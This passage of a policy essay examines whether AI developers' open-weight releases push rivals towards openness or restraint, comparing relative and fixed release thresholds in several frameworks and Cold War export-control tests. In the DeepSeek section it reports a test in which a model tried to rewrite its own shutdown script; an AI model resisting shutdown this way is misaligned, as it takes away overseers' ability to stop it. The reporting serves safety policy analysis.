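That is better evidence than timing. NDTV names DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi K2 as the models that influenced the decision, but Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, more than three months after OpenAI had announced its plan, so it can't have caused the plan. At most it made OpenAI more eager to carry it out. OpenAI still had room for some caution, since it postponed gpt-oss that same month to run more safety tests.

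OpenAI had also been considering an open release for years. In May 2023, Reuters relayed a report that the company was preparing an open-source language model (The Star, *OpenAI readies new open-source AI model*, 2023). That was 20 months before R1 and three months after Meta's first Llama. If a rival prompted the 2023 plan, it was more likely Meta than DeepSeek.

Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day*, asked people in the industry for other explanations of OpenAI's move to open models. Naveen Rao of Databricks, which sells tools for adapting AI models, did not see it as a big reaction to DeepSeek. He thought OpenAI wanted to reach customers it couldn't serve with a closed model, such as a bank that won't let its data leave its own computers. Rao also pointed to Meta, whose Llama models had become the Western standard for open AI. Altman seemed to have Meta in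 mind too, and mocked the clause in Llama's licence that excludes services with more than 700 million monthly users.

The most plausible account is that R1 added urgency to an open model that some people at OpenAI already wanted. OpenAI had done little about open language models for two years, but within ten weeks of R1's release it committed to one.

OpenAI still kept the weights of its best model, GPT-5, private when it launched the model two days after gpt-oss. In *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Goldman (2025) describes the company as keeping its most valuable technology secret. Rao had predicted that the open model would be big but not too big, since OpenAI could hardly publish one that competed with its paid products.

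### Baidu's change of mind

The clearest case is Baidu, the Chinese search company. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued that only closed models made commercial sense and called open-source AI a "wealth trap", according to *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). In February 2025, Baidu announced that it would open its next models, the ERNIE 4.5 series, from June.

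Li told investors that the decision stemmed partly from DeepSeek's success, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. He said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that "open-sourcing can greatly help adoption". Because Li had publicly opposed open models, his statement is some of the strongest evidence available from outside a company that a rival helped change its policy.

By Li's account, Baidu learned from DeepSeek that publishing weights brings in users. If DeepSeek had kept R1 closed and sold it cheaply, Baidu might have cut its prices but would not have learned this. Baidu also made its premium chatbot free from April. It was under pressure because ERNIE had struggled to attract users, though Li said little about that. He told the same investors that the decision reflected "deep confidence in our technology leadership" (Li Dan, 2025).

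Baidu has continued to publish weights. It opened ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base on 6 November 2026 and a related model on 24 November. TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026) reported the second release. Some observers attributed the first release to DeepSeek's influence too, but that is harder to believe because Baidu had by then been publishing models for 17 months and many of its rivals were doing the same.

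Much of the Chinese industry had already opened up before R1, so R1's release was not the cause of the whole industry's openness. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) notes that Alibaba's Qwen models were in development long before R1. Alibaba had been publishing Qwen weights since 2023.

### Why a company would give away a model

Opening a model can make commercial sense even if no rival has done it. One reason is adoption, which matters most to a company that sells products used with the model, because a free model increases demand for them. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud computing, and Webster suggests that people who use Qwen might send more business to Chinese cloud services.

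Webster also thinks the attention DeepSeek received showed Chinese start-ups how an open release can attract investment and talent. American export controls on chips are another reason to release weights. A company short of chips struggles to serve customers while training its next model, but once it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own chips. Publication also helps a challenger that customers don't yet trust. A European bank might never send its records to an unfamiliar start-up in Beijing, but it can run the start-up's model on its own machines.

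The main reason to keep a model closed is revenue. Training a large model is expensive, and a customer who can download it, or rent it from a cheaper host, has less reason to pay the developer. Stanford HAI finds that Chinese developers are trying various ways to make money from open weights, and that it's uncertain whether any of these methods will last. Competitors can also study published weights. OpenAI used to give this as a reason for staying closed, saying that Chinese firms would use its technology to improve their own models. A developer may also keep a model closed because it is dangerous, but since this protects revenue too, outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered.

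A rival's release can make it profitable for a firm to publish its own weights. Suppose a firm earns $50 million a year from access to a model. Publishing the weights would cost it $40 million of that and bring in $10 million of cloud business, so it keeps the model closed. Then a rival publishes an equally good model, most of the customers leave, and the firm's income from access falls to $8 million. Even if publishing now cost the firm all $8 million, the $10 million of cloud business would leave it $2 million ahead, provided that business hadn't also gone to the rival.

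On this reasoning, companies should be most willing to release the weights of models that rivals have already matched, and should keep models that are still ahead closed. OpenAI did roughly that with gpt-oss and GPT-5. Releases of this kind are less worrying than they would seem from their number alone, because each adds little to what people could already download. It would be more worrying if competition pushed a firm to release a model better than any existing open one.

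### American policy and later American models

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federal support for open models, including easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics. Its reasons included that businesses can use open models with data too sensitive to send to a closed provider, and that open models could become global standards and therefore had "geostrategic value". The second reason implies a foreign competitor, but the passage on open models doesn't name DeepSeek.

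The support had some precedent in July 2024, when an agency of the Commerce Department under President Biden advised against restricting open weights on the evidence then available. R1 may well explain why the government went from tolerating open models to promoting them, but the plan's text isn't enough to show that.

Some American developers were more explicit. Reflection AI, a start-up, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight models, and its chief executive, Misha Laskin, called DeepSeek and Qwen a wake-up call. But a company raising money has a strong incentive to present itself as the answer to China. Amazon, which published Ergo in December 2026, also had a motive independent of Chinese competition, because it rents out the computers people use to run such models.

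Gordon (2025), in *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*, treats gpt-oss as part of a wider American effort to catch up with China. By September 2026, Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, was warning that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Concern about Chinese open models was clearly common among Americans in the field, but it is much less clear how many of the American releases would have happened without it.

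### Meta's statements of August 2026

Meta has made competition with China central to its case for open weights. On 10 August 2026, it launched Muse Glimmer, a group of open models that can run on a laptop, and Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay supporting American open-source AI. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the essay presented Meta's openness as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot. Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign open models and wanted Washington to remove "the hurdles" facing American ones, including disadvantages in training data. Meta also said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

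Meta's record fits poorly with the idea that competition from DeepSeek pushed it towards openness. Meta launched Llama in February 2023, almost two years before DeepSeek released R1. Then, as Chinese open models grew stronger, Meta became less open, mixing public releases with proprietary ones. If DeepSeek did push Meta towards openness, the effect took more than a year and a half to appear.

Nolan suggests other motives. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so it needed to regain momentum and reassure investors. A company in that position also has less to lose by giving its models away. The essay's attack on the idea that a handful of companies should control powerful AI was apparently aimed at Meta's closed American rivals. The talk of China may be sincere, but it also supports a request for government help, so it is better evidence of how Meta hopes to persuade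 Washington than of why Meta changed its policy.

Meta has told the government that it must beat DeepSeek and Moonshot at open models, so any limit that led it to withhold a model while they published theirs would be embarrassing.

### Alibaba closes its largest model

Since 2024, Alibaba has had two lines of Qwen models, one with open weights and a larger "Max" line that people could use only through Alibaba's own services. Wallstreetcn's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* describes Qwen3.8-Max as the first Max model with open weights. Alibaba published them on 13 August 2026, about two weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, reports that Alibaba had announced the plan ten days earlier, in the same week that its competitor MiniMax announced a similar one. Both companies said they aimed to reduce costs and remove barriers for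 developers and users.

Three months later, on 16 November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. But Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model with open weights, so Alibaba was largely returning to its normal practice.

TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reports that Alibaba also said it would publish small and medium Qwen4 models one after another. None was available a day after the launch, and Alibaba had given no sizes or dates, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a Korean summary by Park (2026).

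Stan reports that Alibaba had also removed training data meant to improve attack skills, but kept material on defensive tasks such as finding and fixing software flaws. The company added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA que prioriza la ciberdefensa* (2026) connects the filtering to global concern about AI and security.

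None of this explains why the weights stayed closed, and Park found that the launch post didn't mention opening them, so the reason has to be inferred. Safety is possible, but a company that had already filtered its model might have felt freer to publish it. Revenue is at least as likely. Alibaba charged a quarter less for Qwen4-Max than for Qwen3.8-Max, presumably to win paying customers, who would have had less reason to pay if they could download the model.

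The Chinese government may have been involved in the decision on Qwen4-Max. In July it met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Concern about American models such as Claude Mythos Preview had made China more eager to protect its own technology. But Alibaba and Z.ai both published large models in August, so if the government was behind the decision, it must have changed its position in the autumn.

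Alibaba's decision probably kept little general ability from the public. Qwen4-Max came first on only 4 of the 16 tests that Alibaba published. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 48.5 against 67.2 for Kimi K3.1, and anyone with enough hardware could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's decision also fits badly with the theory that companies release whatever rivals have already matched.

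### Whether caution spread from Moonshot

Alibaba was the third large Chinese developer in a month to announce limits on hacking skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) dates Moonshot's announcement to 24 October, and Tencent's followed on 4 November. Developers were also publishing weights throughout this period, so the announcements may not mean that restraint was spreading from one firm to the next.

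| Date in 2026 | Towards restraint | Towards openness |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October | Moonshot announces limits on Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability | Moonshot says it will publish the weights |
| 4 November | Tencent announces limits on Hy4's security data | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 6 November | | Baidu publishes ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base |
| 16 November | Alibaba announces its filter and keeps Qwen4-Max closed | Alibaba promises smaller open Qwen4 models |
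| 24 November | | Baidu publishes ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview |
| 1 December | | Amazon publishes Ergo |
| 3 December | DeepSeek publishes conditions for releasing weights | |

The timing suggests that Tencent and Alibaba did not simply imitate Moonshot. A developer has to filter its data before training on it, and training a very large model takes months. Tencent made its announcement 11 days after Moonshot's, and Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max 18 days after Moonshot's. Both companies had probably decided on their filters before Moonshot said anything publicly. They might have filtered only the later stages of training, as Moonshot did, but a few weeks would be very little time even for that. Moonshot's example could more easily have influenced how much they said about the filters.

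A common cause is at least as likely. Techkoll, summarising the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the limits followed several hacking incidents. Attacks that used Chinese models had been rising since September, so all three developers had the same reason to worry about their reputations. They also answer to the same government, which Webster points out could stop any of them from publishing weights.

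The announcements are evidence against the fear that rivals will rush to supply whatever a careful firm leaves out. Tencent and Alibaba compete directly with Moonshot, yet they advertised that they too were limiting hacking ability. A developer that wanted to profit from Moonshot's caution would have advertised that ability instead.

### Why the order of events can't settle the cause

Developers release so many models that one announcement will often follow another by chance. Suppose six rivals each publish a large model about once every 90 days, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does so within 14 days of any given date is

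1 − e^(−6 × 14/90) ≈ 0.61,

or about 61 per cent. A reporter could therefore find an apparent response to most releases even if no developer paid any attention to the others.

Developers can also react to a rival's release before it happens. Moonshot had said in advance when it planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, so Alibaba could have prepared a response that came out at the same time as the weights, or even earlier.

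A stated intention that later changes is much better evidence of a rival's influence. Li had argued against open models before DeepSeek's success and opened Baidu's afterwards. Altman's change was smaller, because soon after R1 he already thought OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, even if it was not the company's highest priority. There is no similar record of a developer changing its plans towards restraint. Evidence that Moonshot influenced Alibaba would be something like a September plan to publish Qwen4-Max, followed by a November decision to withhold it because of what Moonshot had done.

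There is good evidence that openness has spread between firms, but only suggestive evidence that restraint has. The spread of openness weakens the argument that restraint is futile, because that argument assumes rivals ignore one another, and some of their releases were responses to earlier ones. If R1's publication made Baidu and OpenAI more likely to publish, then keeping R1 closed would probably have led to fewer open releases, or at least later ones.

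The effect was limited, however. Llama and Qwen were available before R1, and OpenAI and Baidu responded partly because R1 surprised so many people. An expected release would probably influence rivals much less, and so would a decision to withhold a model nobody had heard of.

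## What written release policies say about rivals' models

Some developers have written down in advance how rivals' models will affect what they release. A release policy can set a fixed threshold of danger or a relative one, which moves whenever other developers release a better model. A developer with a purely relative threshold has already accepted much of the argument against restraint, because it has decided not to hold back a model that others have matched.

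### Meta's two frameworks

In version 1.1 of its framework, from February 2025, Meta compared each planned model with its own models and those of other companies. It called the comparable ones a "reference class" and used them to track the new model's progress and to choose tests and safeguards.

Rivals' models mattered more in the thresholds. Meta would stop developing a model that reached the highest level, which meant it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, a series of steps that might lead to a catastrophe. According to Meta's glossary, the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival's model could enable the same scenario, Meta's could not meet this definition, however dangerous it was. That largely answers the Center for AI Policy's question about attacks that another model could also enable.

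The middle level, "Do not release", covered models that gave an attacker significant uplift. Meta defined uplift studies as comparisons with a control group that had only existing resources, including "existing AI models". If that group already has a rival's equally good model, Meta's model provides no uplift. A rival's release could therefore move a Meta model from "Do not release" to "Release".

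Two other definitions could exclude a danger before Meta tested anything. The framework applied only to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so it did not cover a dangerous model slightly behind its rivals. It also covered only outcomes that were "net new", meaning that nobody could cause them with existing tools. Meta wrote that it might remove outcomes that stopped meeting its criteria, so if a rival published a model that made some attack possible, Meta could have taken that attack off its list.

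All these comparisons were with existing models. Under this framework, the firm that finishes its flaw-finding model in March could not have justified releasing it by pointing to a rival's plans to release a similar one in June.

The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps the reference class, and Meta now promises to publish test results for the comparable models alongside its own. But it changes the baseline, so that an outcome is now net new if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and "without access to general-purpose AI". The main test is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, and several of the cyber scenarios compare an attack's cost or time with what would be feasible without frontier AI.

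Suppose a break-in costs $100,000 with human experts, $1,000 with a rival's published model and $900 with Meta's. Meta's model saves an attacker 10 per cent compared with the rival's, and about 99 per cent compared with a world without frontier AI. Under version 1.1 Meta could have called the 10 per cent saving insignificant, but under version 2 it would find it hard to deny that its model contributes substantially.

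Meta's policy now uses the phrase "uniquely enable" only in part of its definition of the highest level. A model reaches that level if continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk. A rival's equivalent model might still keep a Meta model out of the highest level under the deployment condition, but not out of the level below, whose definition doesn't include "uniquely enable".

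Meta now uses milder labels for its responses to risk. "Do not release" has become "Deploy with mitigations", and "Stop development" has become "Develop with mitigations". The change is smaller than it sounds, because version 1.1 also allowed Meta to go ahead once it had reduced the risk enough. For open weights, it matters most which mitigations still work after someone downloads the model. Removing dangerous training data might still work at that point, but monitoring users does not.

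Meta's decision still involves judgement, since the company doesn't set a numerical threshold for a substantial contribution. It also considers test results and incidents from other relevant models when it assesses the risk that remains after mitigation. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk then decides. The framework requires Meta to update its published risk report when, for example, a closed model becomes open, so outsiders will get some evidence of how Meta uses its discretion if it opens the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as planned.

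### Permission to lower safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires strong safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology. But OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that once such a system is available, its own safeguards can't prevent as much harm.

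OpenAI can make the change only if it rigorously confirms that the rival has done this and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10. OpenAI requires 8, and a rival releases an equally dangerous system with 4. OpenAI could drop to 5 but not to 3. If another firm adopted the same clause, the two could not push each other's scores towards zero, because each would have to stay above the score of the developer whose release it cited. Both could still end up close to the score of the least careful developer.

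OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival is easy to meet if the rival has published its weights, because almost any hosted service with filters is more protective. The condition about overall risk is then the main constraint, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it.

Anthropic's former clause went further because it also applied when another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protection, so Anthropic could have acted on a forecast. In return, the company promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government for regulation. Google's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is broader still, since it doesn't require a rival to release anything dangerous first. Google describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because some of them protect society only if every relevant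 developer adopts them, and warns that its own adoption may depend on what others do.

European rules also compare a developer's model with open-weight models, but to decide whether its weights need protection against theft. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, based a template for developers mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under this template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a developer has to protect its unreleased weights only if the model is at least as capable as every open-weight model on the market. This is probably the most convincing use of the argument against restraint, because few thieves would bother to steal weights when better ones are free. Even so, a model that is worse overall could be better at helping someone design a virus, so the developer has to compare the relevant capabilities.

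### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek made rivals' models the basis of its whole system. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy, which ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes as the first in China designed specifically for open-weight releases. The policy covers four areas of risk:

- large-scale cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons, including help with designing, acquiring, spreading or using them
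- harmful manipulation, in which a model persuades or deceives large populations or powerful decision-makers
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

METR's template covers almost the same four areas, though it also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek may have written the policy with European law in mind.

DeepSeek separates publishing a model's weights from offering it through its website and programming interface, and approval for one doesn't automatically cover the other. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the company tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the measures meant to reduce its risks work. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek separates ability from tendency because a model that can deceive people poses a different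 risk if it has no inclination to do so. For open weights, though, a harmless tendency is only limited reassurance, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it.

DeepSeek also requires tests without its service's safeguards before it publishes any weights. Such tests can reveal behaviour that the safeguards suppress. ChinaTechNews reports a result from about a week earlier by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down 40 per cent of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12 per cent of the time with them.

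In each risk area, DeepSeek compares the candidate with two reference models, the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed one.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
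| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin |

观察者网 reports that DeepSeek's risk analysis considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it and which abilities would help them. It also reports that DeepSeek's red lines, the levels of risk it would not accept, are based on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability.

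The separate comparisons matter because a model can be ordinary overall but exceptional in one area. TechNode notes that a model's overall benchmark ranking doesn't determine its tier. If a model were L1 for manipulation but L3 for cyberattacks, DeepSeek would have to meet the L3 conditions before publishing it.

The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Outside experts may join when necessary, but the other members work for the company whose releases they judge. DeepSeek tried to limit this conflict of interest by keeping the teams that test safety independent of those that manage releases. It also promised to state in each new model's documentation which risks it had evaluated and why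 it had decided to publish.

However, nobody outside DeepSeek could check the most important judgement. According to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on experts instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for the strongest models. "Documented" means DeepSeek keeps an internal record.

The strictest tier might not have stopped any release in 2026. Leading open-weight models were behind the closed frontier in cyber capability, so they would have been classed as L1 or L2 in that area. There is too little evidence to say the same about biology or manipulation. For now, the L2 requirements probably have the most effect on what DeepSeek publishes.

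### The policy's removal from DeepSeek's website

On the afternoon of 4 December, 观察者网 reported that the document was gone from DeepSeek's transparency page and showed images of the page from both days. It described the document's contents using copies saved by social media users. On 5 December, ChinaTechNews still presented the policy as current and did not mention the removal. By then, no outlet appeared to have reported an explanation or the document's return.

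DeepSeek may have published the summary too early, wanted to correct it, or disliked the reaction. Many developers immediately asked whether the company was abandoning open weights, although it had affirmed its commitment to them at the start of the document. There is no good evidence for preferring one explanation.

Taking down a summary doesn't necessarily cancel the policy it summarises, and 刘 reports that DeepSeek had already set up the ethics committee. The documentation for DeepSeek's next large open-weight model should help show whether the policy is in use. If it includes the promised statement about risks and reasons for release, the policy is probably in use, even if the summary is still offline. If the statement is missing, DeepSeek has probably dropped at least that part.

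### Moonshot's limit

Moonshot's aim not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" resembles the boundary between L2 and L3, but as stated it is not backed by a red line. Moonshot can release a model without violating that aim as long as some closed model is better at hacking.

Under DeepSeek's system, a model's tier can depend on which test is used. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on one cyber index and below it on Moonshot's own test. If V4.1-Flash was the strongest open-weight model at hacking, Kimi would have been L2 by the index and L1 by Moonshot's test. When scores are close, a developer that chooses the test can therefore choose the tier.

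Using the closed frontier as a limit also gives closed developers an influence they may not want. Each time OpenAI or Anthropic launches a model that is better at hacking, with safeguards, Moonshot can publish a better one without any. It isn't clear how this should work for a model with very few users, such as Claude Mythos Preview when only Anthropic's selected partners had it. If Moonshot counted such a model as part of the frontier, it would raise the limit for open weights even though Anthropic had restricted access to it.

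### How relative thresholds drift upwards

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 60. A candidate that scores 54 is L2, so DeepSeek would have to analyse it against the red lines and get the committee's approval. If a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 55 before the committee meets, the candidate becomes L1 and needs only the usual assessment, even though its hacking ability hasn't changed.

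The new classification makes sense if the only concern is marginal risk, because attackers can already download something better. But each developer's release can loosen the rules for the next. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls the resulting rise in danger "risk creep", and the *International AI Safety Report* calls the same problem the "boiling frog".

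An L1 release can't raise the open-weight frontier, since by definition it is below the best model already available. The frontier rises only when a developer publishes a model at L2 or L3, either with approval or because the developer has no such policy. If every developer followed DeepSeek's system, each model that raised the frontier would get at least one red-line analysis.

A purely relative limit like Moonshot's doesn't cap how capable open-weight models can become. Suppose closed models improve by five points every quarter and open-weight developers always stay one point behind. The table compares that limit with a red line at 70 and a required margin of five points, which together rule out any open-weight release above 65.

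| Quarter | Best closed model | Proposed open-weight model | Relative limit only | Red line with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 59 | Publish | Publish |
| 2 | 65 | 64 | Publish | Publish |
| 3 | 70 | 69 | Publish | Withhold |
| 4 | 75 | 74 | Publish | Withhold |

Under the relative limit, open weights rise from 50 to 74 in a year without any developer extending the frontier. The red line stops the rise at 64, as long as everyone observes it and nobody moves it.

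As the tiers stand, however, DeepSeek's fixed red lines apply only to models that match or lead the open-weight field, so they don't cover a model that trails a less careful developer's release. Suppose a rival with no red line publishes the model that scores 74. A DeepSeek candidate that scores 73 is then L1, so the policy doesn't require a red-line analysis, even though the candidate is well past the line. The usual safety assessment might still catch it.

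That might be acceptable if attackers always used the most capable model they could get, but the ARTEX attackers mostly preferred cheap ones. DeepSeek would need to compare models on cost and hardware requirements, not just capability, to notice when an L1 model could cause more attacks than a stronger but more expensive rival.

Relative thresholds also change the incentives to publish first. If two developers each have a candidate at 54, the first to publish needs committee approval, and the second needs a similar review to publish an equal model. Once someone else reaches 55, both can skip review. A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has a reason to wait. If every developer waits, the public gets some extra protection, but a developer with no policy can end the wait for all of them.

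### Choosing between relative and fixed thresholds

The best argument for a relative threshold is that a fixed one can require a developer to withhold weights without protecting anyone. METR's template provides a realistic example of a fixed threshold. It suggests a biological-risk tier in which a developer would not publish a model's weights. A model is presumed to have reached that tier if it does about as well on certain tests as Claude Opus 4 and two other closed models from 2025. The threshold is fixed because those three models don't change.

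Open-weight models have probably passed the template's threshold, since SaferAI's results would put GLM-5.2 ahead of Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025. A firm that followed the template might now have to withhold a model that is less dangerous than one anybody can download. That would deprive researchers of a useful tool and barely hinder a competent attacker. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that fixed standards could put a developer at a competitive disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards.

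Relative thresholds are also easier to apply because a developer can find out whether its model is better than one that has been public for six months, while nobody knows exactly what score on a hacking test makes a model too dangerous. If the older model has caused little harm, that is some evidence that a slightly weaker one will be safe too. The evidence is poor for rare disasters, since an attack that might happen once in twenty years is unlikely to happen in any six-month period.

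A fixed threshold needs a number and a way to measure it. In its template, METR suggests a cyber tier for models that can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. On a similar measure, GPT-5.3 Codex would fall above or below that threshold depending on its token limit. To keep the threshold fixed, a developer would have to fix the testing conditions too, or always test with as much computing power as a serious attacker could afford. With the second approach, the same model's measured capability would rise as computing gets cheaper, which is sensible because its usefulness to attackers would also rise.

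The argument for fixed thresholds is strongest when developers influence one another. Under a purely relative threshold, the most permissive capable rival determines how much risk everyone else may add, and that rival can expect its own release to make later releases easier. Competitors can rely on a fixed threshold, and governments and customers can use it to see when the industry as a whole has reached a dangerous level, which comparisons between one model and the next can hide.

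The Frontier Model Forum considers the choice of baseline an open question and thinks common industry practices might help. Developers can already combine red lines with comparisons to rivals' models more carefully than DeepSeek did. They could test every candidate against the red lines, including those at L1, and only then consider rivals' models to decide whether withholding the candidate would protect anyone. A developer might still publish a model that crosses a red line because a better one was already freely available. But it would have to say that it was lowering its requirements because a rival had released a model first, as OpenAI promises to do in its exception, and the same red line would still apply to the next model.

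## Export-control history and the test of foreign availability

During the Cold War, American companies often objected to controls on exports to the Soviet bloc by saying that if they didn't sell a product, a foreign competitor would. The argument against one open-weight developer's restraint is the same, except that it concerns a single firm instead of a country. In the late 1970s Congress turned the companies' argument into a legal test called foreign availability. If buyers could get comparable goods elsewhere, the government had to lift the control unless the president objected. Officials therefore had to check the claim product by product, and they accepted it in two of the first nine assessments they completed.

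### What an exporter had to prove

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. American law took no account of foreign suppliers until the 1970s, according to *Export Controls* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Under amendments passed in 1977, the president was not to control items that were freely available from other countries unless national security required it.

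The *Export Administration Act of 1979* required the Secretary of Commerce to keep reviewing what foreign suppliers offered. A finding of availability had to be in writing and rest on reliable evidence, such as intelligence reports or a physical examination of the product, and not just on an applicant's uncorroborated claims.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, sets out the detailed rules in Part 768 of the export regulations, *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. A claim has to meet all four criteria, and each has a rough equivalent for open weights.

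| Criterion | Meaning for exports | Rough equivalent for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can obtain it from a third country | People can already download the rival's weights |
| Foreign source | The supplier is outside American jurisdiction | The rival's model doesn't depend on the firm's own weights |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough of the item to make the control ineffective | Enough would-be misusers have the hardware, or a host, to run the model |
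| Comparable quality | The item matches in function, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the reason for the control | The model matches in the dangerous capability, and costs about as much to run |

The quality criterion would rule out many casual claims that AI models are comparable. If a control were meant to limit hacking, an official would have to compare the models' performance on hacking. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro differed on hacking despite their similar general scores.

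Anyone can ask BIS to remove a control at any time. A company that is denied a licence has 90 days to argue that the buyer can get the item elsewhere. Advisory committees of industry and government experts can also certify that an item is available, and the Secretary can start an assessment without a request. The Secretary has four months to decide on a company's claim and 90 days on a committee's.

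If a claim of foreign availability succeeds, the government removes the licence requirement or approves the particular sale. When it removes a control, it also lifts the control on similar products that are no more advanced. DeepSeek's lowest tier follows the same logic, since it exempts models less capable than the strongest open-weight model from special review.

Under Part 768, the Secretary must not let approvals of single sales, each harmless on its own, add up to a sufficient quantity. Suppose a country's armed forces need 1,000 machine tools and can get 300 from foreign makers. One American sale of 50 would make little difference, but 14 such sales would supply the rest. Most company policies lack this safeguard, including any that judge each model only against the last one published.

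### Keeping a control while negotiating

Even when foreign availability is proven, the president can keep a control by deciding that removing it would harm national security. The government must then negotiate with the countries that supply the item to try to end the supply. This override lasts six months, and the president can extend it by up to 12 more if the talks are making progress. If the talks fail, the government must remove the control.

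The 1979 Act also covered future foreign supply. If the president had reason to believe that another country might start supplying a controlled item, and that talks could prevent it, he had to begin them promptly. By analogy, the firm that finishes its flaw-finding model in March would approach its rival before June. Under Part 768, it could hardly claim that the rival's model was already available.

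In one situation, Congress made foreign availability irrelevant. If a buyer had diverted American goods to significant military use in breach of a licence, the Secretary had to refuse it any further goods that contributed to that use, even if it could get them elsewhere. This rule resembles the view that one shouldn't take part in a harm even if someone else would do so instead. But it may have been a penalty meant to deter other buyers, which a consequentialist could also support.

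### How often the claims succeeded

By July 1987 the Commerce Department had started 35 assessments of foreign availability and finished nine. After two of them, it lifted controls on automatic saws for cutting silicon wafers and a type of infrared laser detector. In four others, including those for aerial film and a kind of disk drive, it found no foreign availability. In the remaining three it decided that the products, among them floppy disks, had never needed a licence. It acted on four more products by the end of the year, including jig grinders and a weedkiller, so the early success rate probably understates how well exporters did later.

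GAO was more worried about the delays. The nine assessments took an average of 16 months, against a standard of 90 days, and one unfinished case had been open for almost four years. Foreign manufacturers' technical data was hard to get, and the office responsible had 19 staff. The Commerce Department also hesitated to publish a finding when the Defense Department disagreed. Commerce officials said Defense often disputed positive findings and had never opposed a negative one.

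At that speed the test would be useless for AI models. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking for about six weeks in the summer of 2026. An official who spent 16 months comparing another model with it would finish in October 2027. Still, some of Defense's objections had substance. In the case of wire bonders, machines that connect chips to their packaging, it produced new information that it said disproved the exporters' claim. The Commerce Department still found that foreign availability existed, but by then Defense, which had no interest in the sale, had tested the claim.

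### What survives of the test

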